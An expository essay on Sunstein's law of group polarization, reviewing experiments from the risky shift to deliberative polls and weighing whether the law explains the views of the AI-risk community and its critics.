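# Sunstein's law of group polarization and the AI-risk and accelerationist communities

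## What Sunstein's law says and how it is supposed to work

According to the law of group polarization, people who already lean one way on a question usually lean further that way after discussing it with one another. For example, neighbours who mildly favour gun control will usually favour it more strongly after talking about it together. Psychologists had studied the effect since the 1960s. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called it a law and brought it into political theory, first in a working paper, *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999). Critics have since applied it, or similar ideas, to many groups of like-minded people, including those who fear catastrophe from advanced AI and those who want to build AI as fast as possible.

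Sunstein's wording barely changed when he returned to the subject. He used the same title for an article in the *Journal of Political Philosophy*, *The law of group polarization* (2002). In an essay from the same year, *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* (2002), he wrote that group members "predictably move toward a more extreme point" in the direction of their earlier views. In his book *Going to Extremes* (2009), he wrote that they "usually" do, which is a safer claim.

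Experimenters measure opinion on a scale, say from −5 for strongly opposed to +5 for strongly in favour, and count any move away from the midpoint in the direction the group already favoured as a move to the "extreme". As Sunstein (2000) pointed out in *Deliberative Trouble?*, this definition uses no outside standard, so an extreme view need not be mistaken or even unusual. The result also depends heavily on which question the group discusses. The same people might support better jobs for women and distrust "feminism". Sunstein thought that if one group of them discussed the jobs and another discussed feminism, the two could in theory drift to opposite ends of what is really one dispute.

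In group polarization, the members of a group end up closer to each other, at a more extreme position than where they began, although the name suggests a group splitting towards two poles. Political polarization is the growing distance or hostility between groups. Group polarization can contribute to it. For example, a group that tentatively supports a proposal and a group that tentatively rejects it may start with similar views, talk only among themselves, and finish far apart. But two parties can also come to loathe each other without anyone in either party changing their views on policy.

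Group polarization also differs from conformity. In Solomon Asch's experiments, a subject had to match a line for length after hearing confederates of the experimenter give an obviously wrong answer. People who ordinarily erred less than 1% of the time then erred 36.8% of the time. The confederates offered no reasons, and the subjects who gave way moved to the position the others already held. Three people at +1, +2 and +3 who conformed to their average would meet at +2, whereas polarization would bring them together somewhere above it.

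Cascades more closely resemble group polarization. In an informational cascade, people who know little about an issue copy those who have already spoken. For example, A thinks a toxic waste dump is dangerous, B has no idea and believes A, and C goes along with both, so D needs some confidence to disagree. In a reputational cascade, people go along to keep the others' good opinion, whatever they privately think. In both kinds, people follow a view because others hold it, and no discussion is needed. Sunstein held that polarization sometimes happens through a cascade, but not always.

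### From the risky shift to the general finding

The research began with *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk* (1961), in which James Stoner, a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested the conventional wisdom that committees compromise and therefore play safe. According to Sunstein, Stoner gave male graduate students of industrial management twelve problems, each a choice between a safe course and a risky one. In one, someone with a secure job for life could move to a new company with an uncertain future, and the students had to give the lowest probability of the company proving financially sound that would justify the move. A lower number meant more appetite for risk. Each student answered alone, then the group had to agree on a unanimous answer, and then each student answered alone again, knowing that he was free to differ from the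 group.

In twelve of the thirteen groups, the decisions tended to be riskier than the median member had favoured beforehand. (The working paper gives the number of groups as thirteen in one passage and twelve in another. Sunstein's revision gives only thirteen, and the twelve may have come from the number of problems.) The private answers are more interesting because nobody had to defend them to the others. After discussion, 39% of them had moved towards risk, 16% had moved towards caution, and 45%, the largest share, had not moved. The "risky shift" appeared among the answers that changed, about seven in ten of which moved towards risk.

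Psychologists came to distinguish choice shifts from group polarization. A choice shift is the difference between the group's joint decision and what its members wanted beforehand. Group polarization, in the strict sense, is the movement of the members' own private views. A unanimity rule can produce a choice shift without much polarization if the most stubborn members also hold the most extreme views and the rest give in so that the discussion can end.

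*Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking* (Wallach, Kogan and Bem, 1962) used twelve everyday dilemmas of the same kind and found that the shift in people's private views was still in place two to six weeks later. People who had no discussion showed no shift over time. One early explanation was that groups spread responsibility, so no single member has to carry the blame if the gamble fails. *Diffusion of Responsibility and Level of Risk Taking in Groups* found strong support for this in experiments where male college students stood to gain or lose money on problem-solving tasks.

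Spreading the blame should embolden people everywhere and on every sort of question, so it could not explain group shifts in general. Some problems reliably made groups more careful, including whether to marry and whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. Taiwanese subjects also shifted towards caution on many of the questions where Americans had shifted towards risk. Sunstein argues in the 2009 book that the group's median before discussion best predicts the direction of the shift. The Americans had started on the risky side of those questions and the Taiwanese on the cautious side, and each group moved further in the direction it already leaned. Stoner's own data fitted this pattern, with the largest shifts on problems where the students already leaned well towards risk and hardly any shift on problems where they began near the middle of the scale.

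The term "group polarization" replaced "risky shift" once the effect turned out not to be specific to risk. The textbook chapter *Group Decision Making*, which recounts the change, defines the new term as movement to a position more extreme than any member held at the start. That definition is too strong. The law requires only that the group move beyond its own starting average, and in most cases at least one member already held a position as extreme as the one the group reaches.

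### Argument pools

There are two main explanations of the shift. The first is that a person's position depends partly on the arguments they have heard. Someone who leans towards a proposal will tend to know more arguments for it than against it. So will the other members of a sympathetic group, but they will not all know the same arguments. When they talk, each hears new arguments, most of which support the side they already favoured, and moves further towards that side. On this account, the shift depends on whether the argument pool, meaning all the arguments the members bring to the discussion, favours one side.

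Suppose five people meet to discuss a proposal, and each person's position is the number of arguments they know for it minus the number they know against it. Each knows three arguments for and two against, so each starts at +1. Their arguments for the proposal overlap only in part, and the group has eight distinct ones. Their arguments against it overlap more, and the group has only three. After they share them all, each person knows eight arguments for and three against, and has moved to +5. Nobody was pressured to move, and since all five started at the same position, nobody was trying to match a more extreme member. If a newcomer then raises four objections that none of them had thought of, the count becomes eight for and seven against, and all five return to +1.

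The result also holds if people go by the share of arguments in favour. The five would then rise from 60% to 73%, and the newcomer would bring them down to 53%, below where they began. But it requires the members to know different things. If all five had arrived with the same three arguments and the same two objections, they would have learned nothing from discussion and stayed at +1. Sunstein gives roughly this explanation for why discussion changes few minds on old public controversies such as capital punishment, where people have already heard the arguments.

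### Social comparison and shared identity

The second main explanation relies on people comparing themselves with others, not on arguments. It assumes that people want to be seen, by others and by themselves, as holding an admirable position. On questions of risk, most people like to think of themselves as reasonably daring, which they can judge only by comparison with others. Until the others speak, nobody knows where the group's average lies, and each member assumes that he or she is more daring than average. Once members state their positions, some find that they are more timid than they had supposed and become more daring to recover their place, which raises the average. This differs from conformity because they want to be a little more daring than the average rather than match it.

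If this is right, people should shift when they learn the others' positions, even without discussion. They do, but only about half as much as they do after discussion. Sunstein cautioned that this shift may not come from a desire to look good, because other people's views are also evidence, and a person who moves on hearing them may be trying to get the answer right. He thought the research supported both mechanisms, but noted that one experiment, on willingness to give up money for the sake of fairness, found support for social comparison and none for argument pools. He also suggested a possibility that nobody seemed to have tested directly, which is that people asked alone may tone down their real views for fear of seeming extreme, then feel free to express them among others who agree.

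The psychologist John Turner and colleagues proposed a competing account, which they called self-categorization. On this account, people who think of themselves as members of a group try to match their picture of a typical member. The typical member need not hold the group's average view, because being typical means differing least from insiders and most from outsiders. Suppose four members stand at +1, +2, +3 and +4, and a rival group stands at −1. The members at +2 and +3 are equally close to their fellow members, but the one at +3 is further from the rivals and so is more typical. The group's average is +2.5, so if everyone moves towards +3, the group becomes more extreme. If the rivals stood at +5 instead, the member at +2 would be more typical, and the same group should become more moderate.

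On this account, polarization is a form of conformity in which people move toward a position beyond the group's average. Sunstein did not treat the account separately in 1999 because he thought it overlapped with the other two, and in the revision he judged that it fits best where people can easily tell insiders from outsiders. People in movements and online communities usually can, so the account probably deserved more space than he gave it.

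### What strengthens the shift and what reverses it

A sense of shared identity strengthens group polarization. People move further when they find the other members friendly and similar to themselves, and further still when a rival group appears. A discussion should therefore polarize its members less if they think of themselves as "people" than if they think of themselves as "Republicans" or "defenders of the Second Amendment".

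The effect of anonymity seems to depend on whether people think of themselves as a group. In a 1990 experiment that Sunstein describes, the psychologist Russell Spears and colleagues had students discuss affirmative action, theatre subsidies, privatization and the phasing out of nuclear power. Some sat at computers in separate rooms, and others sat facing each other in a shared office. In each arrangement, the experimenters told some students that they were taking part as members of a group, first-year psychology students, and gave the others no such reminder. All the students heard that people like them tended to favour a particular side. Polarization was greatest among the separated students who had been reminded of their group and smallest among the separated students who had not. The reminder made no significant difference among students who could see each other. Anonymity alone, then,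 did not increase polarization, but it seems to have strengthened the effect of group identity when the experimenters had prompted it. Sunstein applied the finding to internet forums, many of which combine anonymity with a strong group identity.

Unlike the mechanisms above, exit can make a group more extreme without anyone changing their mind. If five members hold positions of 0, +1, +2, +3 and +4, their average is +2. If the member at 0 leaves, the average rises to +2.5. The group also loses some objections, so its next discussion is more one-sided. An outside observer may not be able to tell whether the members persuaded one another or the doubters left.

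One side of a question is sometimes easier to argue for. Sunstein, David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found that mock juries setting punitive damages, the money a defendant pays as punishment, went above their median member's figure even when the jurors had begun low, although the simple form of the law predicts a fall. They attributed this to "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that in a case against a corporation, arguments such as "we need to send a powerful signal" carry more weight than appeals for restraint. Most of the law students they asked agreed that the higher figure is easier to argue for. Such advantages depend on local norms. Sunstein expected very large shifts where the advantage lies with the side a group already favours.

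A group can also move away from its initial leaning if it hears new arguments for the other side, as in the example above, or if a member knows the answer to a factual question. Groups of six with three people from each end of the scale tend to converge toward the middle. In such groups, opinions converged most on obscure facts, such as how far the town of Sodom lies below sea level, and least on familiar public questions. According to Sunstein, a mixed group with a few dissenters will still polarize if it leans one way overall, and two opposed camps will converge less if their positions are fixed and each sees the other as a separate group. Deliberative polls, which give a varied group balanced briefing papers, show no systematic polarization.

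### Sunstein's own limits

These are statistical regularities, and Sunstein was clear that some groups do not polarize. He thought people could shift for rational reasons, such as hearing good arguments or caring about their reputation. But in his view, even entirely rational steps can lead people into error when the pool of arguments is skewed. His defence of people who shift is a bit generous, because a member who knows that everyone in the group started out sympathetic has reason to suspect that some objections are missing, and to give less weight to the arguments they hear.

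The extreme view may also be the right one. Sunstein thought polarization had probably fuelled the antislavery movement, and he observed that moderates who talk only to one another become more entrenched in their moderation in the same way. *Deliberative Trouble?* defends a place for enclave deliberation, which is discussion among like-minded people with little exposure to opposing views. Mixed groups tend to give the least weight to members of low status, who may need to work out what they think among themselves before anyone else will listen. Enclaves can also breed fanaticism, so Sunstein wanted them to stay open to outside argument. Showing that a group has polarized therefore doesn't settle whether its view is right, and neither does the group's new confidence.

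The last limit, which matters most for any community that has been talking for years, is that the experiments were one-off meetings, mostly of strangers. Sunstein reasoned that groups that meet repeatedly should keep shifting until their members hold views more extreme than anyone held at the start. He called these repeated rounds "iterated polarization games" and thought them far more realistic than the laboratory version. But he knew of no study of them, and he found no adequate explanation in the literature for why groups stop polarizing when they do. His own guess was that some outside shock intervenes, such as new members, new facts, or leaders with an interest in changing course.

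The argument-pool example suggests a more ordinary reason. By the end of their first meeting, the five members have shared all eleven arguments, so they would have no new ones to share at a second. For the shift to continue, somebody has to keep finding new arguments for the favoured side, doubters have to keep leaving, or members have to keep competing for standing by taking stronger positions.

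## Where experiments confirm the law and where they do not

Members can also keep shifting without new arguments if they go on repeating the old ones. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) suspected that repetition causes part of the shift. In one experiment, they varied how often each group member spoke about an issue and how often he or she heard the others speak about it. People who stated their view repeatedly became more extreme, and the effect was stronger in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments. A community that has discussed one subject for years exposes its members to far more repetition than a laboratory session does, so their views may keep shifting after they run out of new arguments.

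Most of the early experiments tried to explain the shift. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis of 21 articles found that argument pools and social comparison both contribute, with arguments tending to have the larger effect. The later experiments on politics and law are more useful for predicting which groups outside the laboratory will shift.

### Colorado and the mock juries

In the best-known political test, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007, *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*) put 63 Colorado citizens into ten groups, usually of six people. Five groups came from liberal Boulder and five from conservative Colorado Springs. To make sure that people fitted their city's reputation, the experimenters sent home anyone in Boulder who liked Dick Cheney, then the Republican vice president, and anyone in Colorado Springs who did not. They did not screen for views on the three discussion topics,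 which were civil unions for same-sex couples, affirmative action by employers, and an international treaty on global warming. Each person answered anonymously on a scale from 0 to 10, talked with the group for fifteen minutes, tried to agree on a joint verdict, and then answered anonymously again.

In almost every group, the members' private answers became more extreme and more alike. The two cities' answers had overlapped a good deal beforehand, but they moved apart. On the climate treaty, most of the Colorado Springs conservatives began neutral and finished strongly opposed. Strictly speaking, the law predicts nothing for a group that starts at the midpoint, so their general conservatism seems to have set the direction of the shift.

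Groups in the two cities moved in opposite directions on the same questions, so a news story or a loaded phrase that affected everyone alike could not have produced the result. But ten groups is a small sample, and the experimenters picked people because they thought alike. Sunstein also describes no comparison group that answered twice without talking, and no later check on whether the shift lasted.

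*Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) was a much larger study, with more than 500 mock juries drawn from over 3,000 people eligible for jury service. The jurors read about a personal injury case, including both sides' arguments, and each chose a level of punishment from 0 to 8. Then each jury of six had to agree on a verdict. If the median juror had chosen 4 or more, the jury's verdict was higher than that median. If the median was below 4, the verdict was typically lower. For example, juries were harsher than their median member towards the builder of a defective yacht on which a man nearly drowned, and more lenient in the case of a shopper who fell when an escalator stopped.

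The same juries also set damages in dollars, where rhetorical asymmetry gives jurors who argue for a higher figure an advantage. In 27% of cases, the award was at least as high as the highest figure any member of the jury had favoured before deliberating.

Nobody had sorted these jurors by politics, and they had all read both sides' arguments, yet their verdicts were still more extreme than their earlier private judgments. This suggests a shared reaction to one case can be enough to start the shift. However, the study compared those private judgments with a unanimous verdict, so it shows only a choice shift, whereas the Colorado experiment measured private views both before and after discussion.

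### Judges

The evidence from courts is only suggestive. In 1999, Sunstein drew on a study by Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller of the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia. Judges there were then supposed to uphold a government agency's reading of the law if it was reasonable. Cross and Tiller compared panels whose judges were all appointed by presidents of one party with mixed panels. When the majority's politics suggested it would be hostile to the agency, mixed panels upheld the agency 62% of the time and single-party panels only 33% of the time. Sunstein thought group polarization was a reasonable guess at the cause, though he conceded that there was "no smoking gun".

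The other half of the data fits the law badly. Where the judges' politics suggested sympathy for the agency, mixed panels upheld it 86% of the time and single-party panels 71%. Sunstein treated both figures as "over 70%", but if like-minded judges push each other further, the single-party panels should have upheld the agency more often than the mixed ones. The gap between 62% and 33% also has another explanation. A lone judge from the other party can threaten to write an embarrassing dissent, which would restrain the majority on a mixed panel even if judges on single-party panels never became more extreme. Also, no one recorded what the judges thought before they conferred.

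Sunstein and his colleagues later collected tens of thousands of votes from federal appeals courts, which assign judges to three-member panels at random. In the areas of law where the parties' appointees differed, Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 15 percentage points more often than Republican appointees overall. The gap was 34 points between all-Democratic and all-Republican panels. The largest example is gay rights, where the gap grew from 41 points to 86. Nearly all of that growth came from Democratic appointees, who cast liberal votes 57% of the time overall and 100% of the time on all-Democratic panels. Republican appointees did so 16% of the time overall and 14% of the time on all-Republican panels.

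These votes are better evidence than the earlier study because there are far more of them and they cover many areas of law. Since judges are assigned to panels at random, the gaps also suggest that a judge's colleagues affect the vote. But we can't tell from the figures how much of each gap comes from like-minded judges becoming more extreme and how much from mixed panels becoming more moderate. In three areas (abortion, capital punishment and national security), the make-up of the panel made no difference. Sunstein argues that judges' convictions in these areas are too strong for colleagues to change, and he called this a caution about his central claims. The same caution applies to any community whose members settled their views long ago.

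### Deliberative polls and Sunstein's reply

The main evidence against a general law comes from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin pioneered. The organisers invite a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing papers, and divide them at random into small groups with a moderator. The groups question panels of experts. Participants fill in an anonymous questionnaire before and after the discussions.

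In a British poll on crime, the share of participants who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57% to 38%, and belief in stiffer sentences fell from 78% to 65%. Both majorities shrank, the reverse of what the law would suggest. In an American poll, support for making divorce harder rose from 36% to 57%, so a minority view became the majority one. Other results looked more like polarization. For example, support for more legal pressure on fathers to pay child support rose from 70% to 85%.

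Sunstein replied that the setting is unusual because outsiders supply the facts and arguments, and that an effort at balance should be expected to cut large majorities down to small ones. He later pointed to the moderators as well. He also argued that much of Fishkin's data supported the law anyway, and that the rest probably reflected statistical noise, the briefing materials and the particular people in the groups.

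The claim that the data supported him has not held up. The percentages he cited describe everyone at the event, whereas the law is about what happens inside each small group. *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) measured the changes group by group in 21 deliberative polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 groups. Each group discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 cases. The group moved further in its original direction in only 45.4% of them, slightly less often than expected by chance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average group moved 0.022 towards the midpoint. This is less than the shift in a group of twenty if five people each moved by a tenth of the scale.

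Participants in these polls changed their views by about a fifth of the scale on average, but in different directions, so the changes mostly cancelled out. Fishkin is one of the paper's four authors, so he was assessing his own method, but the sample is far larger than the Colorado experiment's.

Sunstein's point about the setting is much stronger, and Luskin and colleagues largely share it. They expect everyday discussion to polarize people, because participants tend to be alike, know little about the issue, and want each other's approval. Their data cannot show which part of the deliberative poll prevents this, because the groups are varied, well briefed and moderated all at once, and don't have to agree on a verdict. Balanced information alone is probably not enough, since the mock jurors had it too and still polarized.

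Other experiments with mixed groups had similar results. For "America in One Room", described in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues brought more than 500 registered voters together for a long weekend to discuss five national issues, and asked a control group the same questions. According to Political Science Now's *Partisan Polarization Is Alive and Well, but Is It Insurmountable?*, participants stayed in the same small group throughout, even at meals, and the researchers concluded that fact-based discussion of this kind reduces extreme partisan division. That finding concerns political polarization, while *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* is closer to a test of Sunstein's law. The researchers randomly assigned people to tables in town-hall meetings on American fiscal policy, surveyed them before and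 after, and found patterns of persuasion inconsistent with the law.

*Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 undergraduates, in groups made up of opposed subgroups. The subgroups should have moved apart if social comparison within each was the main force, and together if people were responding to arguments. They moved much closer together. The usual polarization effect also appeared, but it was small by comparison. These results are consistent with the law for like-minded groups, but they mean that the law is a poor fit for a community with real internal opposition.

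### Like-minded groups with rules and without

To find out whether like-mindedness or the lack of structure produces the shift, experimenters have to vary one and hold the other steady. Researchers in Finland did this in 2012 with group discussions of immigration. They surveyed people in the Turku region, excluded those with moderate views, and randomly assigned the rest to like-minded or mixed groups. The 207 participants formed ten groups favourable to immigration, five opposed to it, and eleven mixed groups with four people from each side. Every group had a factual briefing, a trained moderator, and written rules about respecting other views and giving reasons for their own.

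The opponents of immigration became more tolerant, even when they talked only to other opponents. People also learned about as much in like-minded groups as in mixed ones. In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) compared the participants in the same experiment who became more extreme with those who became more moderate, and found no difference in social background, thinking or emotional profile. They also object to the habit of treating moderation as a good outcome and polarization as a suspicious one.

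The result for the opponents is striking, but it comes from only five groups. Of the 183 opponents invited, 97 did not attend, and those who came held milder views than those who didn't. The briefing also left out statistics on crime and unemployment because they were too controversial. This was reasonable, but it may have kept some of the opponents' favourite arguments out of the opening material, although they were free to raise them later. The briefing may therefore have caused part of the effect that the researchers attribute to the discussion.

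A second Finnish experiment varied the structure of the discussion instead. The researchers put 187 Finnish speakers in like-minded groups to discuss the status of the Swedish language in Finland. Groups that simply talked tended to polarize, while rules and a facilitator reduced or prevented this in the others. Of all these studies, this one tests Sunstein's reply most directly, and it supports his view that the setting is important. It also narrows his law, because similar groups on the same topic can shift or not depending on how they run the conversation.

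In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried to widen a skewed argument pool with a language model. The model followed an assembly where 19 students, most of whom already cared about sustainability, discussed how to make their campus sustainable. It generated objections from imaginary absent people, such as local shop owners worried about costs, and the students put some of these concerns to an expert panel. The students also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them, but they had been in other discussions all day, so the tool may not have caused this. Fulay and Roy did not measure whether the students' own positions on sustainability became more or less extreme.

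*Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion after deliberation to people selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments, and warns that standard measures of polarization may miss these changes. If one person goes from +1 to +3 and another from +3 to +1, both have changed their minds, but the usual measure shows no change because the group's average is the same.

### Questions of fact

Much of the dispute about AI concerns a probability, and the law may work differently for probabilities. Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, an extract from a 2015 book by Sunstein and Hastie, applies the law to forecasts. Its example is a scale from 0 to 8 for how likely a product is to reach a sales target, where 6 means "more probable than not" and 7 means "overwhelmingly likely". Sunstein and Hastie write that a group whose median is 6 will usually settle on 7, and one whose median is 3 on 2. This happens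 partly because people grow more confident when others agree with them.

In two online experiments reported in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2019), Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions on which partisans tend to give biased answers. Participants then saw the estimates of others in their own party and could revise their own. Both parties became more accurate and the gap between them shrank, whereas the law implies that each should have become more extreme.

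The participants exchanged numbers without discussion, so there was no pool of arguments to skew. Their questions also had known answers, and people who roughly know an answer may stick to it and move the others' estimates toward it. Nobody knows the chance of an AI catastrophe even roughly. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that like-minded company always distorts factual beliefs, but it is weaker evidence about a community that argues at length over a question no one can yet check.

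### A checklist for real communities

The law is best supported when a group meets the first four conditions below. The last condition concerns what an observer needs in order to show that the group shifted.

1. The members lean the same way on the question under discussion. Sharing a general outlook may be enough, as it was in Colorado, but a community can be united on one question and divided on the next, so a critic has to say which question he or she means.
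2. Nobody supplies balanced material. An online forum has no briefing papers, but its members may still read their critics closely, and how often they do is something an observer can check.
3. No moderator or rule makes members consider the other side. A community's own norms of debate might do part of this job. Whether they do depends on how people behave in practice, and a stated commitment to open-mindedness is not enough.
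4. Members think of themselves as a group, and something keeps reminding them of it, such as a shared name or a rival camp.
5. Someone has measured the same people before and after they talked. Without that, a rise in the community's average could come from new recruits or from exit. Even with it, events in the world may have moved everyone, so the observer also needs similar people who followed the same events without joining the discussion.

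## The case against the AI-risk community, and its replies

The AI-risk community is made up of several overlapping groups that take seriously the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Many members are rationalists, who gather around LessWrong, a forum about reasoning well that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Others are AI safety researchers or effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Members of the community often express their fears as a P(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

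Critics have accused the community of most of what Sunstein described, usually without mentioning him. You On AI Field Guide's *Group Polarization*, a web page, does apply his law to people alarmed by AI. It describes a hard core moving from "AI raises serious concerns" to a fear of the "existential capture of human cognition". That fear differs from the AI-risk community's fear of extinction, and the page is also weak evidence because it is anonymous.

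In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), the psychologist Steven Pinker accused people who discuss extinction from AI of sharing "a bad epistemic habit" with parts of the rationalist and effective-altruist movements. He wrote that they start with a couple of assumptions and then add one dubious assumption after another. Koçak, Puranam and Truong's *Why They Disagree* (2026) provides a little evidence on this. It used language models to extract the arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that pessimistic conclusions rested on only slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 compared with 5.47.

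In autumn 2026, Pinker took up the subject again with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the community's most widely read bloggers. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that extends from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. Alexander (2026) replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that Pinker had doubted several times that the models would get much better. Pinker's answer in November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens with a scenario Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, judged that the two men disagreed only about the nature of the machine. Their dispute is mainly about AI and has little to do with group polarization.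 The criticisms closest to Sunstein's come from people inside the community or near it.

### Which arguments people hear

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had taken part in a rationalist summer camp, wrote in a 2023 essay that he was uneasy because a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, and no community had put the same effort into arguments against. He quoted a fellow forecaster who compared this to Christian apologetics. Far more people defend Christianity full-time than attack it full-time, so even a fair-minded person investigating it will find more and better-developed arguments in its favor. Similarly, someone who finds the case for AI risk absurd is unlikely to spend years in the field refuting it.

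This argument pool is skewed before anyone speaks. Sempere also described how the skew could persist even when many sceptics turn up. He had heard enthusiasts say that each newcomer has a different reason for rejecting the case for AI risk, and that enthusiasts can win newcomers over by answering those reasons one person at a time. Suppose the community has eight arguments and ten newcomers each have a different objection. Each newcomer has one objection to weigh against eight arguments, and probably gives way. If the newcomers had pooled their objections, they would have had ten to weigh against the eight arguments.

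But counting arguments treats them all as equally good. If the community has a sound answer to each of the ten objections, pooling the objections adds nothing, and the newcomers are right to change their minds. The forecaster whom Sempere quoted made a similar concession. Defenders of evolution also built up many rebuttals to creationists, and they were correct. Still, the skew undermines the claim that the arguments must favour the community because its members win most of their debates.

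Sempere acknowledged that he was reacting to a worldview he had absorbed between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody still held in that form. He also put his own P(doom) by 2070 at around 10%, so he was objecting to estimates such as 80%, but still thought the risk important.

LessWrong's voting system and editors can skew the pool further by determining which posts people see. In a 2025 discussion of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, one commenter blamed "trapped priors", meaning beliefs so firm that a person explains away any evidence against them. Readers can easily repair a gap in an argument from their own side, so it doesn't trouble them, but a gap in the other side's argument looks fatal because they don't know how to repair it. The commenter thought this systematically biased the choice of posts to promote, and suggested giving some of the forum's "optimists" a say in it.

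A trapped prior can occur in a person who never talks to anyone, so it isn't group polarization. It contributes to group polarization when people who share one choose what everyone else reads. The commenter thought both sides had this problem but gave no count of promoted posts, the obvious way to check.

The usual reply is that members do read their critics. For example, Alexander replied in turn to the four arguments in Pinker's open letter. This helps the community on the second item of the checklist for real communities, balanced material. But reading a critic to answer him is a weak substitute for having a colleague who holds the critic's view and spends years improving it.

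### Standing, money and insularity

Sempere noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where the community is strongest, tended to become more worried about AI. He suspected that leaders there equated a high P(doom) with being rational, which gave everyone a reason to be persuaded. This is close to social comparison, since members of a community that admires rationality above all would compete to seem rational, as Stoner's students may have competed to seem daring. Robbins quotes Pinker as dismissing Alexander's estimate of the risk as "moods with decimal points". If Pinker is right, a group should find such numbers especially easy to shift, because they are based on little besides mood.

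Sempere also felt pressure to accept Soares's argument that multiplying the probabilities of several steps, a common way of estimating the risk, gives estimates that are too low. He would have preferred to give some weight to both possibilities. Another effective altruist described a similar pressure towards high estimates, and worried about how different their views might have been in other company.

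About ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, went further in a long anonymous essay in early 2023. They argued that the movement tries to correct the biases of individuals and neglects the make-up of the group. By their account:

- Employers and funders look for people who are "value-aligned", which in practice means people who accept a particular package of views.
- The movement welcomes "shallow" criticism, such as a technical correction, and resists "deep" criticism of its leaders or basic assumptions.
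- Most of the money comes from a few closely connected sources, so someone with a deep criticism has good reason to keep it private.

Their best example was an entry to the movement's own contest for criticism. It warned about conflicts of interest in taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed soon afterwards. The entrant used a pseudonym for fear of harming their career, and the entry did not win a prize.

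Academic researchers who studied the field's culture also concluded that these circles had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They traced how web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions sustain it. This makes enclave deliberation likely, because the same people may meet as colleagues, grant applicants and forum users. But neither the researchers nor the anonymous essayists measured anyone's opinions before and after discussion, so they describe conditions in which the law predicts polarization but don't show whether it occurred.

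Members can reply that they saw the danger early. In posts on group belief from 2007, Yudkowsky compared a group that loses its doubters to a liquid cooling by evaporation. The fastest molecules escape, leaving the rest colder on average, and when the doubters leave a group, nobody remains to restrain the believers. He advised groups to tolerate dissenters for longer than seems justified. This is a clear account of what happens when doubters leave, and few movements have described their own likely failure so well. But knowing about a bias is evidence of good intentions, and much weaker evidence that people have avoided it. The complaint in the anonymous essay, which appeared more than fifteen years later, was that critics still found it safer to keep quiet.

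### Where the worry came from

Yudkowsky's history doesn't fit the claim that discussion among like-minded people produced the community's fear. If it had, the founders should have started out mildly worried and grown more so. But in the late 1990s Yudkowsky wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible, and in 2000 he co-founded an institute to build it. Most of his circle were technology enthusiasts, whose company should have made him even more eager. Within a few years he had instead decided that such an AI would probably be disastrous unless somebody first worked out how to make it safe.

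So group polarization is a poor explanation of how the idea began. It could still explain why later members hold it so strongly, because most of them joined after Yudkowsky had changed his mind, when the community already leaned his way.

A second reply is that scientists from outside the community are worried too. Alexander (2026) gives evidence of this in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, though he was answering a different charge, that AI companies invented the danger for profit. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. Both began to warn the public in 2023, long after they had built their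 reputations outside the community. The third, Yann LeCun, says he isn't worried.

Hinton and Bengio are the best evidence, because neither owed his career to the community. Other names on Alexander's list are weaker evidence. Dario Amodei, for example, was debating strategy with Yudkowsky in 2013, before he co-founded the AI company Anthropic. This shows, as Alexander argued, that Amodei's concern predates his company, but it also shows that he took part in the community's conversations early on.

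The survey also has critics. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some researchers thought an earlier round, with 2,778 respondents, was biased towards alarm, and noted that funders of effective altruism had partly paid for the organisation behind the survey. A funder's sympathies could affect the wording of the questions, though they don't make thousands of answers false. Sempere raised the harder problem that people in the industry may already have absorbed the community's concerns. By 2024 it would have been hard to find an AI researcher who had never heard its arguments. The survey therefore shows that the worry extends well beyond the community, but it is weaker evidence of how many people reached it independently.

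### What agreement is worth

The most general reply is that a belief's social origin does not refute it. Sunstein would agree, since he never took polarization as proof of error. An argument does not get stronger or weaker because friends have repeated it to each other for twenty years, so a critic has to find the faulty step.

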